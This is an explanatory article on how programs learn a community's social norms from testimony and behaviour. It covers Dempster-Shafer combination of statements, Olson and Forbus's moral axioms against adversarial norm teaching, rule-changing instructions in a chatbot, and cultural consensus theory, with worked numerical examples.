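# Extracting social norms from a community's opinions and behaviour

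## What a social norm is and how one can be extracted from a community

A social norm is an informal, usually unwritten rule about how members of a group should behave. For example, people lower their voices in a library and avoid asking colleagues what they earn. Anyone who breaks a norm risks a sanction, which is a response that penalises the behaviour, such as a frown or a damaged reputation. Members learn their group's norms over years, but newcomers and software that acts among people have to work them out much faster.

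Computer scientists came to the subject through multi-agent systems, in which many programs ("agents"), often with different owners and goals, share one environment. The agents need rules to avoid interfering with each other, and human societies were the obvious model. Computer scientists now apply some of the same tools to human communities. A program takes in what members say, and sometimes what they do, and produces explicit rules.

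Extracting a community's norms is worth attempting because unwritten rules have drawbacks. *Engineering the emergence of norms*, a review by Haynes, Luck and colleagues of research on norms in multi-agent systems, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of a society without law. Its members may disagree about what a norm requires and when it applies. They can rarely change a norm on purpose, and enforcement is haphazard. To resolve the uncertainty about what the norms are, Hart proposed a "rule of recognition", which specifies which norms count as law and so turns unwritten rules into a code. Extracting norms from a community is meant to reduce the same uncertainty, though the result need not have the force of law.

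### The parts of a norm

A norm has three parts: a context, a behaviour and the deontic status it gives that behaviour in that context. A behaviour is obligatory if people must do it, impermissible if they must not, and optional if they may choose. "Permissible" covers both obligatory and optional behaviours. For example, talking loudly (behaviour) is impermissible (status) in a library (context), but its status changes at a football ground.

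Statements about norms seldom contain all three parts. For example, "do not share my medical records" is normative testimony, a statement that conveys a norm. It specifies a behaviour and a status but no context. The speaker may or may not want the rule to hold when she arrives unconscious at a hospital, and a listener who writes down the rule without a context is guessing whether she does.

A norm's status can also be unclear. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) imagine a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. The newcomer looks for signs of disapproval and sees none. Throwing shells is apparently allowed, but the newcomer can't tell whether it is optional or obligatory. A method for learning norms therefore needs some way to record that a behaviour is one or the other without guessing which.

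Olson and Forbus, computer scientists at Northwestern University, built a program that reads English sentences and stores each norm as a "frame" with slots for context, behaviour, status (which they call evaluation) and prevalence. Prevalence is how often people do the behaviour, on a scale from "never" to "continuously". A frame must include a behaviour and at least one of status and prevalence. The context may stay empty, because a learner often doesn't know it.

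### What people do, what they approve of, and what they think others expect

The slot for prevalence is there because "norm" has two meanings in ordinary speech. An injunctive norm is what members think should be done, and a descriptive norm is what members usually do. Anyone could check the claim "people never eat on the bus" by riding the bus and counting, but no count of passengers would confirm "you should not eat on the bus". Olson and Forbus illustrate the difference with cheating, which is quite common but which few people would call permissible.

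In Olson and Forbus's scheme, a frame holds an injunctive norm if its status is obligatory or impermissible, and a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously". Some frames meet neither definition, including one of their examples, which records eating on the bus as rare and as "omissible", meaning either optional or impermissible. Olson and Forbus accept this and treat a frame as a potential norm.

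Other researchers combine behaviour and approval in one definition. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom Haynes and colleagues quote, held in 1986 that a norm exists to the extent that individuals usually act in a certain way and are often punished when others see them act differently. Under this definition a norm can exist to a greater or lesser degree, which suited Axelrod because he wanted to study how norms grow and decay. The definition is a problem for anyone who starts from opinions, because a survey of the members would turn up a rule that everybody endorses even if most people break it, and Axelrod would say that such a rule hardly exists.

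Descriptive norms can cause errors, but they also influence behaviour, because what others do is itself a motive. Olson and Forbus cite 1990 experiments in which the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren found that people littered more where litter already lay. A program that predicts behaviour therefore needs both kinds of norm, and it must not confuse them if it also gives advice.

A normative belief is one person's belief that a norm holds, such as "playing music in the office is wrong". It is distinct from that person's beliefs about everybody else, for instance that their colleagues expect silence. Such expectations are central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. As Haynes and colleagues report it, a social norm exists only if a large majority of the group expect most members to comply.

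People's own views of a behaviour can differ from what they believe others think of it. In a hypothetical firm, nearly every employee sees nothing wrong with leaving at five but believes that the others disapprove of it, so they all stay until seven. Leaving at five would come out as optional in a survey of the employees' own views, but as impermissible in a survey of what they believe their colleagues think. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for this state, in which most members privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. The two surveys measure different things, so anyone who wants "the norms of the firm" has to decide whether to ask about employees' own views or their beliefs about their colleagues' views. Conversely, if all the employees privately favoured a new rule but none of them knew that the others did, the rule would have complete support but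 would not yet be a norm on Bicchieri's definition.

### Where a group's norms come from

The oldest way to create norms in computer science is to design a set of rules before the agents start to interact. Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024), in *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, take their basic definition of norm synthesis from a 1992 paper by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who did the early work on such rules. The designer has to know every state that the system can reach and everything that the agents might do in it. Haynes and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by the same pair for the point that explicit design can be extremely hard. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, add that a fixed set of rules typically loses relevance in a complex environment that keeps changing.

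This is why researchers are interested in "online" synthesis, which produces or revises norms while the system runs. In IRON, an online mechanism by Morales, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, a designer specifies which situations count as conflicts, such as a collision between two cars, and the program generates rules that keep the agents out of them. The agents take no part in making the rules. Most online mechanisms are centralised in this sense, and in 2020 Morris-Martin and colleagues knew of only one that distributed the work among the agents. Their *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (2023) added another, in which agents that have trouble with the current rules can request a change and dedicated components then revise the norms.

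Norms can also emerge without a designer. Agents meet, learn from how each meeting went, and gradually settle on the same action. Haynes and colleagues call this stable pattern a convention as long as nobody punishes departures from it. It becomes a social norm once members start to treat it as an obligation and sanction those who ignore it. Norms that emerge this way are not necessarily good. Duelling, for example, was a social norm among army officers, and so strong that many of them broke the law to comply with it. Haynes and colleagues therefore recommend that a system's owner detect and evaluate an emerging pattern before encouraging or discouraging its spread.

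A newcomer faces a different task, which is to identify rules that already exist. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) gives a formal version of this problem. It defines a normative system as a set of restrictions that removes some of the actions open to the agents. The newcomer has a list of possible normative systems but doesn't know which one is in force. The paper proves that for some systems, the newcomer cannot find this out, however it behaves.

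A newcomer to an office who never cycles to work will not discover whether bicycles may stand in the corridor, although wheeling one in would settle the question. If two candidate rules differ only in a situation that the newcomer can neither bring about nor witness, the newcomer cannot tell by experiment or observation which one holds. Asking colleagues might reveal the answer, provided that they know the rule and answer honestly, and this is a large part of the case for learning norms from what people say.

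The remaining route starts from the members' agreement. A program or a chairperson collects what the members believe or would accept and derives a rule from it, called a consensus norm. A newcomer's conclusion is correct if it matches a rule already in force, but a consensus norm may be new to everybody, so the test is whether the members agree on it.

### The label "norm synthesis via group consensus"

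Norm synthesis is the automatic construction of explicit norms for a group, though writers differ over what it includes. Kadir and colleagues describe a cycle in which norms emerge and a program then detects them and writes them down in a structured form, to make implicit social norms explicit. This is much broader than IRON's aim of preventing conflicts between agents.

In 2024, the two researchers who developed the norm frame used the longer phrase, "norm synthesis via group consensus", for a method of theirs that learns norms from testimony. They did not define the phrase, but cited *A categorization of runtime norm synthesis in normative multi-agent systems* (Kadir and Selamat, 2019), a paper from a 2018 conference. That paper starts from the premise that norms are never constant, so rules should ideally emerge without a designer specifying each one by hand. It covers synthesis at runtime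 in multi-agent systems, whereas the 2024 method deals with people who make statements such as "you don't have to wear shoes in public".

In the 2024 method, the learner weighs each statement by how far it trusts the speaker, combines the statements with belief functions (a calculus for partial and conflicting evidence), and accepts a norm when the support is high enough. Nobody confers or votes in this method either. The aim is to find out what a population believes, whether or not the belief is morally right. This is closer to the newcomer's task than to a group making a rule for itself. The label covers both and doesn't specify what kind of agreement "consensus" requires.

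### Nine colleagues and two rules about music

An invented example shows how much this matters. Nine colleagues share an office, seven from one team and two from another. Two rules are under consideration, and backing a rule means being willing to accept it for the office.

| Rule | Team of seven | Team of two | Whole office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no music aloud | 6 of 7 (86%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
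| B: ask before playing music | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

Both rules have the same context, the shared office. Rule A makes playing music aloud impermissible. Rule B makes asking first obligatory, and leaves the music itself optional for someone who has asked and met no objection. Of the seven people on the team, six support A and four support B, so at least three support both. They aren't contradicting themselves, because they could live with either rule.

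Consensus, in the sense of unanimity, requires every member to accept the rule. Both rules fall well short, because three colleagues withhold their support from each and one would be enough to block it. Unanimity fully protects the team of two, but it also lets a single awkward colleague in the team of seven block any rule, so the office would probably end up with no rule about music.

Survey researchers usually have high statistical agreement in mind, meaning a share of supporters above some threshold. Both rules have six supporters out of nine, so both pass at a threshold of 60% and both fail at 75%. No threshold for the office as a whole can separate them. But Rule B has a majority in each team, while Rule A would bind two people who both reject it, because of votes from the team next to them. To detect this difference, a method needs data on who belongs to which team and has to treat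 that as relevant.

Consensus can also mean the agreed result of a discussion, and the table is of very little use in predicting it. The nine might talk for half an hour and decide on headphones, a rule that nobody had proposed at the time of the count. Or they might adopt Rule B because the supporters of A listen to the other team and decide that the matter isn't worth a quarrel. This kind of agreement doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A colleague who still thinks that music in an office is wrong can accept the outcome and keep to it, and a survey of normative beliefs the next day might find the same six supporters for each rule.

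## Learning norms from statements about what should be done

The 2024 method for "norm synthesis via group consensus" comes with an invented example. A visitor goes to see Mary, a friend who has moved to a remote island where a people called the Flarps live. In the library, Mary whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, the visitor sees a barista whose boss has just scolded him yell at a customer to put on shoes. After hearing more remarks about shoes, the visitor is quite certain by evening that the Flarps don't require them, but can't tell whether they forbid them or leave the choice to each person.

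The method is a theory of how the visitor should reach that conclusion from those remarks. Its two developers supported it with axioms, proofs and this example, but did not run any experiments.

### Encoding a statement

In the theory, a normative belief has the three parts of a norm plus the set of people who hold it. A piece of normative testimony has the same three parts plus the speaker and the setting in which they spoke. Mary's remark is recorded as (Mary, wearing shoes, in public, "omissible", at the library). The theory includes the setting because it affects how much a listener should trust the speaker. The learning function takes all the testimony about one behaviour in one context and returns a single normative belief, which it ascribes to the whole group.

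Mary has ruled out only that wearing shoes is obligatory. It could still be optional or impermissible, and "omissible" covers both, which is an example of deontic ambiguity. Taken strictly, "you may" rules out only that an action is impermissible, so it leaves the same doubt as the peanut shells on the steakhouse floor. It therefore counts as evidence for the pair {obligatory, optional}, which together make up "permissible".

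When people say that someone "may" do something, they usually mean that she is also free not to do it. If a host tells a guest that she may take off her shoes and then scolds her for keeping them on, the guest has a fair complaint. Olson and Forbus's 2021 program therefore treats "may" and "can" in an instruction as meaning optional, on the principle that someone who gives instructions should be as specific as possible. In a question such as "Can I eat here?", they argue, "can" means permissible, because the person asking only wants to know whether eating is forbidden.

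To translate English into the encoding, the program parses a sentence, keeps the possible meanings of each word, and looks for a modal ("should", "may", "must not"), a human action and, if there is one, a place. In "You can run in the park", "run" could describe flowing water, but the program discards that meaning because a norm must be about something people do. The program treats "should", "must" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" all as obligatory, which loses a distinction that many English speakers would want to keep.

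Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that conveyed norms, half about what people should do and half about how often they do it, and on 135 sentences that did not. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The 135 included near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library", which reports an event without stating a rule. The program found a norm in all 100 and wrongly found a norm in 4 of the 135. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.98. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Since those questions came from the training sentences, they show only that the program retains and combines what it reads. The test included no hints, irony or half-finished sentences, which people often use to convey norms.

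### How far to trust the speaker

In the 2024 theory, a statement supports a belief only as far as the listener trusts the speaker to have expressed it honestly. Just counting statements would be simpler, but people don't always say what they think. Demarcus shouted while his boss was watching, and a meat-eater at dinner with vegans may declare that eating animals is wrong. The listener's trust is called speaker reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the setting. It would be higher for Demarcus if his boss weren't in the room.

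Nobody can check the number directly, because Demarcus's thoughts are not observable. Whether he scolds barefoot customers is not a sure test, since people may think an act wrong and never scold anyone for it. (Whether to learn from beliefs or from such responses is a separate dispute.) The developers instead propose the "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis, in which the listener estimates how often he or she would be truthful in the speaker's position and assigns that figure to the speaker. For example, a visitor who would be truthful with a friend in a library nine times out of ten gives Mary 0.9. If the same visitor would be truthful in front of an angry boss only three times out of ten, Demarcus gets 0.3.

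This may be a fair account of how people judge each other, although a listener from a blunter culture would overrate the islanders' candour. The developers concede that it is incomplete for software, because a program has no rate of candour of its own to project onto others. They suggest starting artificial agents with needs and desires similar to human ones, and call the problem open. Until someone solves it, a designer has to set the figures by hand, as Olson and Forbus did in 2021 when they gave every statement 0.9.

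Bayes's theorem could use the probabilities of honesty to revise a prior probability for each possible norm after every statement. The developers object that nobody has such priors, or the conditional probabilities that the theorem also needs, because beliefs can't be observed like dice. Equal priors don't solve the problem. If obligatory, optional and impermissible each start at one third, then permissible starts at two thirds because it covers the first two, and a newly arrived visitor has no grounds for that figure.

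Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, avoid the problem. They apply a probability from a question that one can answer to a related question that one can't. Here, the probability that Mary is candid is 0.9. If she is candid, she believes that shoes are omissible. She is a Flarp, and the theory takes a member's belief to be a belief of the group. So the argument that the Flarps believe shoes to be omissible is sound with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is unsound, in which case it supports neither that conclusion nor the opposite one.

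### Dempster-Shafer theory and a worked case

In Dempster-Shafer theory, a listener divides one unit of support, called mass, among sets of possible answers. Mass on a set means that the evidence supports the answer being in that set but doesn't favour any answer within it. The possible answers here are the three statuses, so mass can go to one status, to a pair, or to all three. Mass on all three is uncommitted and represents ignorance. In a step called discounting, a listener who trusts a speaker at 0.8 puts 0.8 on what she stated and leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

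Belief and plausibility then describe the support for any status or pair. Belief is the total mass on it and on anything inside it. Plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, which equals 1 minus the belief in everything else. Before the visitor has heard anything, "permissible" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

Suppose one colleague says "you should not play music in the office" and the listener trusts her at 0.8. Another says "you may", and the listener trusts him at 0.6. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first statement by each mass from the second, and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets.

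| | "May": permissible, 0.6 | "May": uncommitted, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Should not": impermissible, 0.8 | nothing in common, 0.48 | impermissible, 0.32 |
| "Should not": uncommitted, 0.2 | permissible, 0.12 | uncommitted, 0.08 |

No act is both impermissible and permissible, so the product of 0.48 is conflict. The rule discards it and divides the other products by the remaining 0.52 so that they sum to 1. Impermissible gets 0.615, permissible gets 0.231, and 0.154 stays uncommitted. The belief in impermissible is therefore 0.615, and its plausibility, which includes the uncommitted 0.154, is 0.769.

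A learner that has to act needs a definite answer, so in the 2024 theory a group holds a norm if the midpoint between belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. The developers chose this threshold arbitrarily and note that a lower one would make the learner more gullible and a higher one more sceptical. The midpoint for impermissible is 0.692, so this learner accepts no norm about music. With Mary at 0.9 and Demarcus at 0.3, the conflict is only 0.27. Omissible then has a belief of 0.863 and a plausibility of 0.959, which puts its midpoint at 0.911, just above the threshold. Optional and impermissible each have a belief of zero when taken separately, which matches the visitor's uncertainty at the end of the day.

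How a learner interprets "may" can decide which norm it accepts. Suppose a colleague whom the learner trusts at 0.9 says that people must ask before playing music, and another, trusted at 0.6, says that they may. If "may" covers both obligatory and optional, the two statements are compatible, and obligatory ends with a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, well over the threshold. If "may" means only optional, the statements conflict. The midpoint between belief and plausibility for obligatory then drops to 0.826, and the learner no longer accepts a duty to ask, only that asking is permissible.

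Under this kind of "group consensus", one trusted speaker is enough to establish the norm of an entire population. A single uncontradicted statement with reliability r has a midpoint of (1 + r)/2, which reaches 0.9 when r is 0.8. The developers acknowledge that their function does not distinguish members who have said nothing from those who have spoken. They suggest that a stricter version would require testimony from every member of the group.

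### How the theory's own function differs from Dempster's rule

The 2024 theory doesn't use Dempster's rule quite as it stands. The developers begin with five axioms for any function that learns norms from testimony:

- It should build on what the statements have in common.
- The order of the statements should not matter.
- Nor should the way in which the learner groups them.
- Considering the same statement again should add nothing, so the visitor can't become surer by brooding on Mary's whisper.
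- No speaker should override another completely.

Dempster's rule meets the first three requirements and fails the last two. It counts a repeated statement twice. And if the visitor trusts Mary completely, and so assigns a mass of 1 to omissible, Demarcus's testimony has no effect on the result.

The theory's function fixes both failures. If a statement leaves nothing uncommitted, the function first scales its mass down to leave 0.1 uncommitted, so another speaker's statement can still change the result. It also tracks which statements each body of evidence contains. If one body includes the other, the function returns the larger one, and if they have no statement in common, it applies Dempster's rule. For the two colleagues, both statements already leave something uncommitted and neither repeats the other, so the function gives the figures in the table.

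The function is undefined when two bodies of evidence only partly overlap. Two visitors who had both listened to Mary and then talked to different islanders could not merge their conclusions, and would have to combine the individual statements instead.

The method takes little computation. Each additional possible answer doubles the number of sets in a Dempster-Shafer calculation, but three statuses give only eight sets, counting the empty one, so combining two statements takes a bounded number of steps. The total work grows in proportion to the number of statements the learner searches plus the number it finds relevant.

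A sixth axiom, consistency, requires that the learner never accept two norms that contradict each other. A midpoint above one half means that the belief in a status is greater than the belief in everything outside it, including any other status. If the learner accepted an act as both obligatory and impermissible, each belief would have to be greater than the other, which is impossible. Any threshold above one half therefore guarantees consistency, and 0.9 is far above it. A related proof shows that any act accepted as obligatory is also accepted as permissible, because all the mass that supports a status also supports any pair of statuses that contains it.

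The developers deliberately left out another inference. A population may believe that harming people is impermissible, and war involves harm, but it doesn't follow that the population believes war is impermissible. People are often inconsistent in this way, and a theory meant to describe their beliefs has to allow for it.

### When the group is divided

In an example from Olson and Forbus's 2021 paper, four people and a sign disagree about eating on the bus. The driver says that you may, two friends say that you should not, a stranger says that you should, and the sign says that you can. With each statement assigned 0.9, the resulting belief is 0.47 for optional, 0.47 for impermissible and 0.04 for obligatory. This seems right because the evidence is split.

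But if a third friend says "do not eat on the bus", the belief that eating is impermissible rises to 0.90 and its midpoint passes the threshold, although only three of the six statements support it. Dempster's rule combines statements by multiplication, so at a reliability of 0.9 each further statement on one side cuts the relative support for the other side to about a tenth. The result depends on how many more statements one side has than the other, and hardly at all on the total. If 101 people said that you should not eat on the bus and 100 said that you may, the learner would have a belief of 0.91 that eating is impermissible, whereas a survey would show that the community is almost evenly split.

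The problem comes from the premise that a member's belief is a belief of the group. If all the speakers are reporting on a single fact, those who disagree with the majority must be mistaken or insincere. Even on that assumption, 100 contrary statements out of 201 should make a listener doubt that each speaker is 90% reliable. The theory cannot revise that figure, whereas other methods estimate a person's cultural competence, the share of the group's answers that the person knows, from the answers themselves.

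In the office with the two music rules, six colleagues would accept a ban on playing music aloud and three would not. If the six said "you should not" and the three said "you may", each with a reliability of 0.6, the learner's belief in the ban would be 0.94. That figure would not show that everyone on the smaller team opposed the ban.

### Keeping the split visible

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues had earlier also used Dempster-Shafer theory, but with a different rule for combining evidence. They began with experiments on people. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), they showed 100 online participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path. Each participant saw four pictures and had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed to do there. Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do,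 or what one is supposed to do. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions mentioned reading and 68% studying. Of the 56 most frequent permissions, seven for each of eight scenes, only five appeared in more than one scene.

In a second experiment, 360 participants judged lists of 14 actions per picture. For permissions, half of each list came from the most frequent answers for that scene, and half from the most frequent answers for other scenes. Participants judged 97.2% of the actions from the same scene permissible, but only 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. Participants thus agreed strongly about what belongs in a place, even for actions that only a third of the earlier participants had mentioned unprompted. A low count in free answers is therefore weak evidence against a norm, because people may endorse a rule that didn't come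 to mind.

Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm processes these data one respondent at a time. For each action, it updates belief and plausibility by taking a weighted average of each old value and the value that the new answer supports. With weights of 0.9 for the old value and 0.1 for the new one, a belief of 0.5 would rise to 0.55 after a "yes". The interval between belief and plausibility starts wide and narrows as answers accumulate, and its centre approaches the share of respondents who said "yes". In their test, with 30 respondents for each scene, the algorithm learned that running is acceptable on a jogging path but not in a library.

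Averaging preserves disagreement, whereas Dempster's rule amplifies it. But with fixed weights, the latest answers count most, so a "yes" followed by a "no" gives a slightly different result from a "no" followed by a "yes". Sarathy and colleagues regard this sensitivity to order as something a designer can adjust, but it would violate an axiom of the 2024 theory.

A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, examines a learner that isn't sure where it is. Two simulated agents move from a library into a boardroom, and the second can't tell the rooms apart near the threshold between them. Of the human participants, 42% had said talking is permissible in the library. The first agent ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for this norm, which contains the human figure. The second counted some boardroom evidence towards the library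 and ended with 0.57 to 0.78, which is above the human figure. Its interval was narrower because it had used more observations. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the learner has seen a lot of evidence, some of which may belong to another context.

### Extreme conflict and hearsay

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, concerns evidence that conflicts almost completely. To adapt his example to norms, suppose one source assigns 0.99 to obligatory and 0.01 to optional, and another assigns 0.99 to impermissible and 0.01 to optional. Optional is the only status that both sources support, so the rule discards the other 99.99% of the combined mass as conflict and assigns optional a mass of 1, even though both sources consider it very unlikely.

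The 2024 function handles this case. Because neither source leaves any mass uncommitted, the function treats 0.1 of each source's mass as uncommitted, which gives 0.47 for obligatory, 0.47 for impermissible and 0.01 for optional. But it does this only when the uncommitted mass is exactly zero. If each source had left one part in 100,000 uncommitted, the function would have made no adjustment, and optional would have received 0.835. Requiring a fixed minimum of uncommitted mass for all evidence would be a better fix.

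A single statement, as the theory encodes it, can't create Zadeh's pattern, because it supports only one status or one pair of statuses. But two polite speakers can still produce a norm that neither believes. Suppose one islander thinks shoes are impermissible but says only "you don't have to wear them", while another thinks they are obligatory but says only "you may wear them". If each statement has a mass of 0.9, the overlap between omissible and permissible, which is optional, gets a mass of 0.81 and a midpoint of 0.905, and so becomes the norm of the Flarps. Discounting for extreme conflict doesn't help, because the two statements don't conflict under the rule.

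Hearsay is probably the more frequent problem, because Dempster's rule assumes independent evidence and people repeat each other. If one employee says that you shouldn't leave at five and the learner trusts her at 0.6, the midpoint is 0.8 and the learner withholds judgement. If a colleague who only heard this from her repeats it, and the learner trusts him equally, belief rises to 0.84 and the midpoint to 0.92, which is enough for the learner to accept the norm. The axiom about repeated statements doesn't prevent this, since it covers only the same instance of testimony, and a second speaker's statement counts as a new one.

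In the firm where everyone stays until seven for fear of the others' disapproval, a program would encounter a lot of such hearsay. A planned change to the 2024 theory would strengthen the independence requirement by counting only each speaker's most recent statement. This would stop one person from adding evidence by repeating themselves, but a rumour passed through ten people would still count ten times. To correct for that, a program would need a record of who heard what from whom, which ordinary conversation seldom reveals.

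### False teaching and moral axioms

Teachers can also deliberately mislead, or sincerely pass on vile norms, and a learner that relies on testimony alone will absorb both. In the 2021 work, the weight given to a speaker represented "moral trust". This offered some protection, but the learner would trust hardly anyone in an immoral population, so it could not learn what that population believes. The 2024 theory drops moral trust, and its developers warn against letting norms learned this way guide a machine's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

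Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, had already built guardrails of this kind. They gave a program five fixed moral axioms. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering freedom, hindering access to resources and unfairness, and the fifth requires helping. To evaluate kicking a dog, the program looks up in its knowledge base that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, and concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible. The program treats conclusions from the axioms as knowledge and conclusions from testimony as beliefs, and it adopts a belief only where it has no knowledge. Its attitude therefore doesn't change, however many people teach it that kicking dogs is good.

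The test drew on a task from developmental psychology, in which researchers ask a child whether a forbidden act would be all right if an authority allowed it. Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from earlier studies and reversed the norm in each, creating an "Inverted World" where hitting people, eating with your fingers and talking back to your teacher are obligatory. They trained two programs on this world, one with the axioms and one without, and questioned both about the 109 distinct cases.

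| Cases | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral: resisted the false lesson | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Conventional: learned the local rule | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program with axioms resisted all 27 false lessons that violated a prohibition, but only one of the seven that violated the obligation to help. This is because a prohibition on harming rules out every particular way of harming, while an obligation to help doesn't make every particular way of helping obligatory. The program therefore can't derive a duty to share or to assist the injured, and an inverted teacher can teach it that you should not help someone who is hurt. Olson and Forbus suggest that more specific duties, such as "donate once a year", might reduce the problem.

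The test also favoured the axioms. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to fit their principles, and they added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. The results show that the mechanism works once someone has settled which acts count as harm. They are much weaker evidence that it would correctly distinguish moral from conventional cases in a community that the designers hadn't thought about.

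The axioms almost always leave conventions to the group. The program adopted the Inverted World's table manners, for example. On moral questions, the group has no say over what the program adopts. Olson and Forbus intended this because they hold that the principles are universal and that some societies' moral beliefs are simply wrong. Olson has elsewhere described the axioms as transcendental norms that humans collectively agree upon. That sounds like a checkable claim about consensus, but the program applies the axioms whether or not anyone agrees with them.

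The harder question is who decides which norms count as moral. The only convention that the program refused to learn was talking back to your teacher, because its knowledge base linked talking back to harm. It would have refused even if the community valued arguing with teachers. Some fixed limits are still worth having in a program that advises or acts, and one mistaken refusal seems tolerable alongside 27 correct ones. But a program that is supposed to report what a community believes should keep the axioms out of its report. The 2023 program can do this because it distinguishes knowledge from belief, as long as its users ask for the belief.

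### Instructions that change over time

The same group later moved from a population's beliefs to one person's changing instructions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) set out axioms for common strategies for resolving conflicts between norms. Their 2025 paper, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, applied such reasoning to a program's plans. In its example, Karli first tells an assistant "Do not share my medical records". After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, and after she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

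The order of these statements matters because Karli is amending her own rule. The 2024 theory of testimony would instead treat them as partly conflicting evidence, whose order is irrelevant. The assistant treats everything as impermissible by default and checks before each action whether she has permitted it. A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition, and a later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. A narrower prohibition always makes an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first. Where two rules only partly overlap, the prohibition applies. These rules are cautious, which suits medical records. For harmless acts such as walking or sitting, the researchers consider it more reasonable to treat everything as permissible by default.

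The full version, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), adds proofs for each type of conflict and a test with a chat program called SocialBot. In one test dialogue, a user named Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer. The bot gave the expected response in all 1,536 dialogues, but these were synthetic and covered a single kind of action, and the researchers had written the expected responses themselves. The result therefore mainly confirms that the program implements its rules.

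The rules work because only Karli has authority over her records, so her latest statement can settle the matter. Nobody has that authority over music in a shared office. SocialBot can't weigh several people's beliefs against each other, and Olson and colleagues leave that for future work.

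## Estimating the shared answer and who knows it

Anthropologists had to weigh different people's answers long before anyone built a SocialBot. A fieldworker in an unfamiliar community gets conflicting answers to her questions and doesn't know which answers are right or which informants to trust. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the answers alone. The method, called cultural consensus theory, estimates each person's cultural competence from how often they agree with everyone else, so nobody has to set a speaker's reliability by hand.

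The theory makes three assumptions. First, all the informants share a single set of answers that are correct in their culture. Second, the informants answer independently, so two of them agree only because both know the shared answer or because of a lucky guess. Third, each person's competence is the same on every question, so the questions must cover one topic and be about equally difficult. Someone who knows a lot about sailing may know nothing about tennis. The simplest version also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess without favouring either answer.

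### From matching answers to competence

On a yes/no question such as "May you eat at your desk?", a person with competence D knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses, with a one-half chance of being right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore D + (1 − D)/2 = (1 + D)/2.

The fieldworker has no answer key, so she can't observe this figure, but she can count how often two people give the same answer. Both know the correct answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The expected matching rate M is D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2, which rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2M − 1.

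One pair of people gives only the product of their two competences, but three people give three products, which are enough to find each person's competence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl answer 40 questions about their office. Ann matches Ben on 28 answers and Carl on 28, while Ben and Carl match on 25. The matching rates are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.625, so the products are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.25. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben and Carl each have a competence of 0.5, so the fieldworker can identify Ann as the best informant without knowing any of the correct answers.

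Larger groups have far more pairs than people (41 people form 820 pairs), and because of chance variation, no set of competences fits every product exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use factor analysis to estimate one competence per person, choosing the values whose products come as close as possible to the observed table.

The products would be the same if every competence had the opposite sign. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) prove more generally that if one answer key fits the data, its reverse fits equally well, with everyone who was usually right now usually wrong. They suggest choosing the version in which most informants are right. The theory therefore assumes that most members know the culture, and doesn't derive this from the data.

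### Weighting the votes

Once the competences are known, Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each answer. A person with competence D is right with probability (1 + D)/2 and wrong with probability (1 − D)/2, so their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by (1 + D)/(1 − D). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)).

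Suppose three colleagues answer the question whether you may play music in the office:

| Competence | Answer | Probability of being right | Odds factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |

"No" wins by 2.94 to 1.24, even though "yes" has twice as many votes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds for "no" are 19/(1.86 × 1.86), or 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.85. Outvoting the expert would take five colleagues with a competence of 0.3, and "yes" would then have a probability of only 0.54. In large groups, as Batchelder and Romney point out, the weighted vote and a simple majority mostly give the same result, so the weights matter most when only a few people have answered and their knowledge is unequal.

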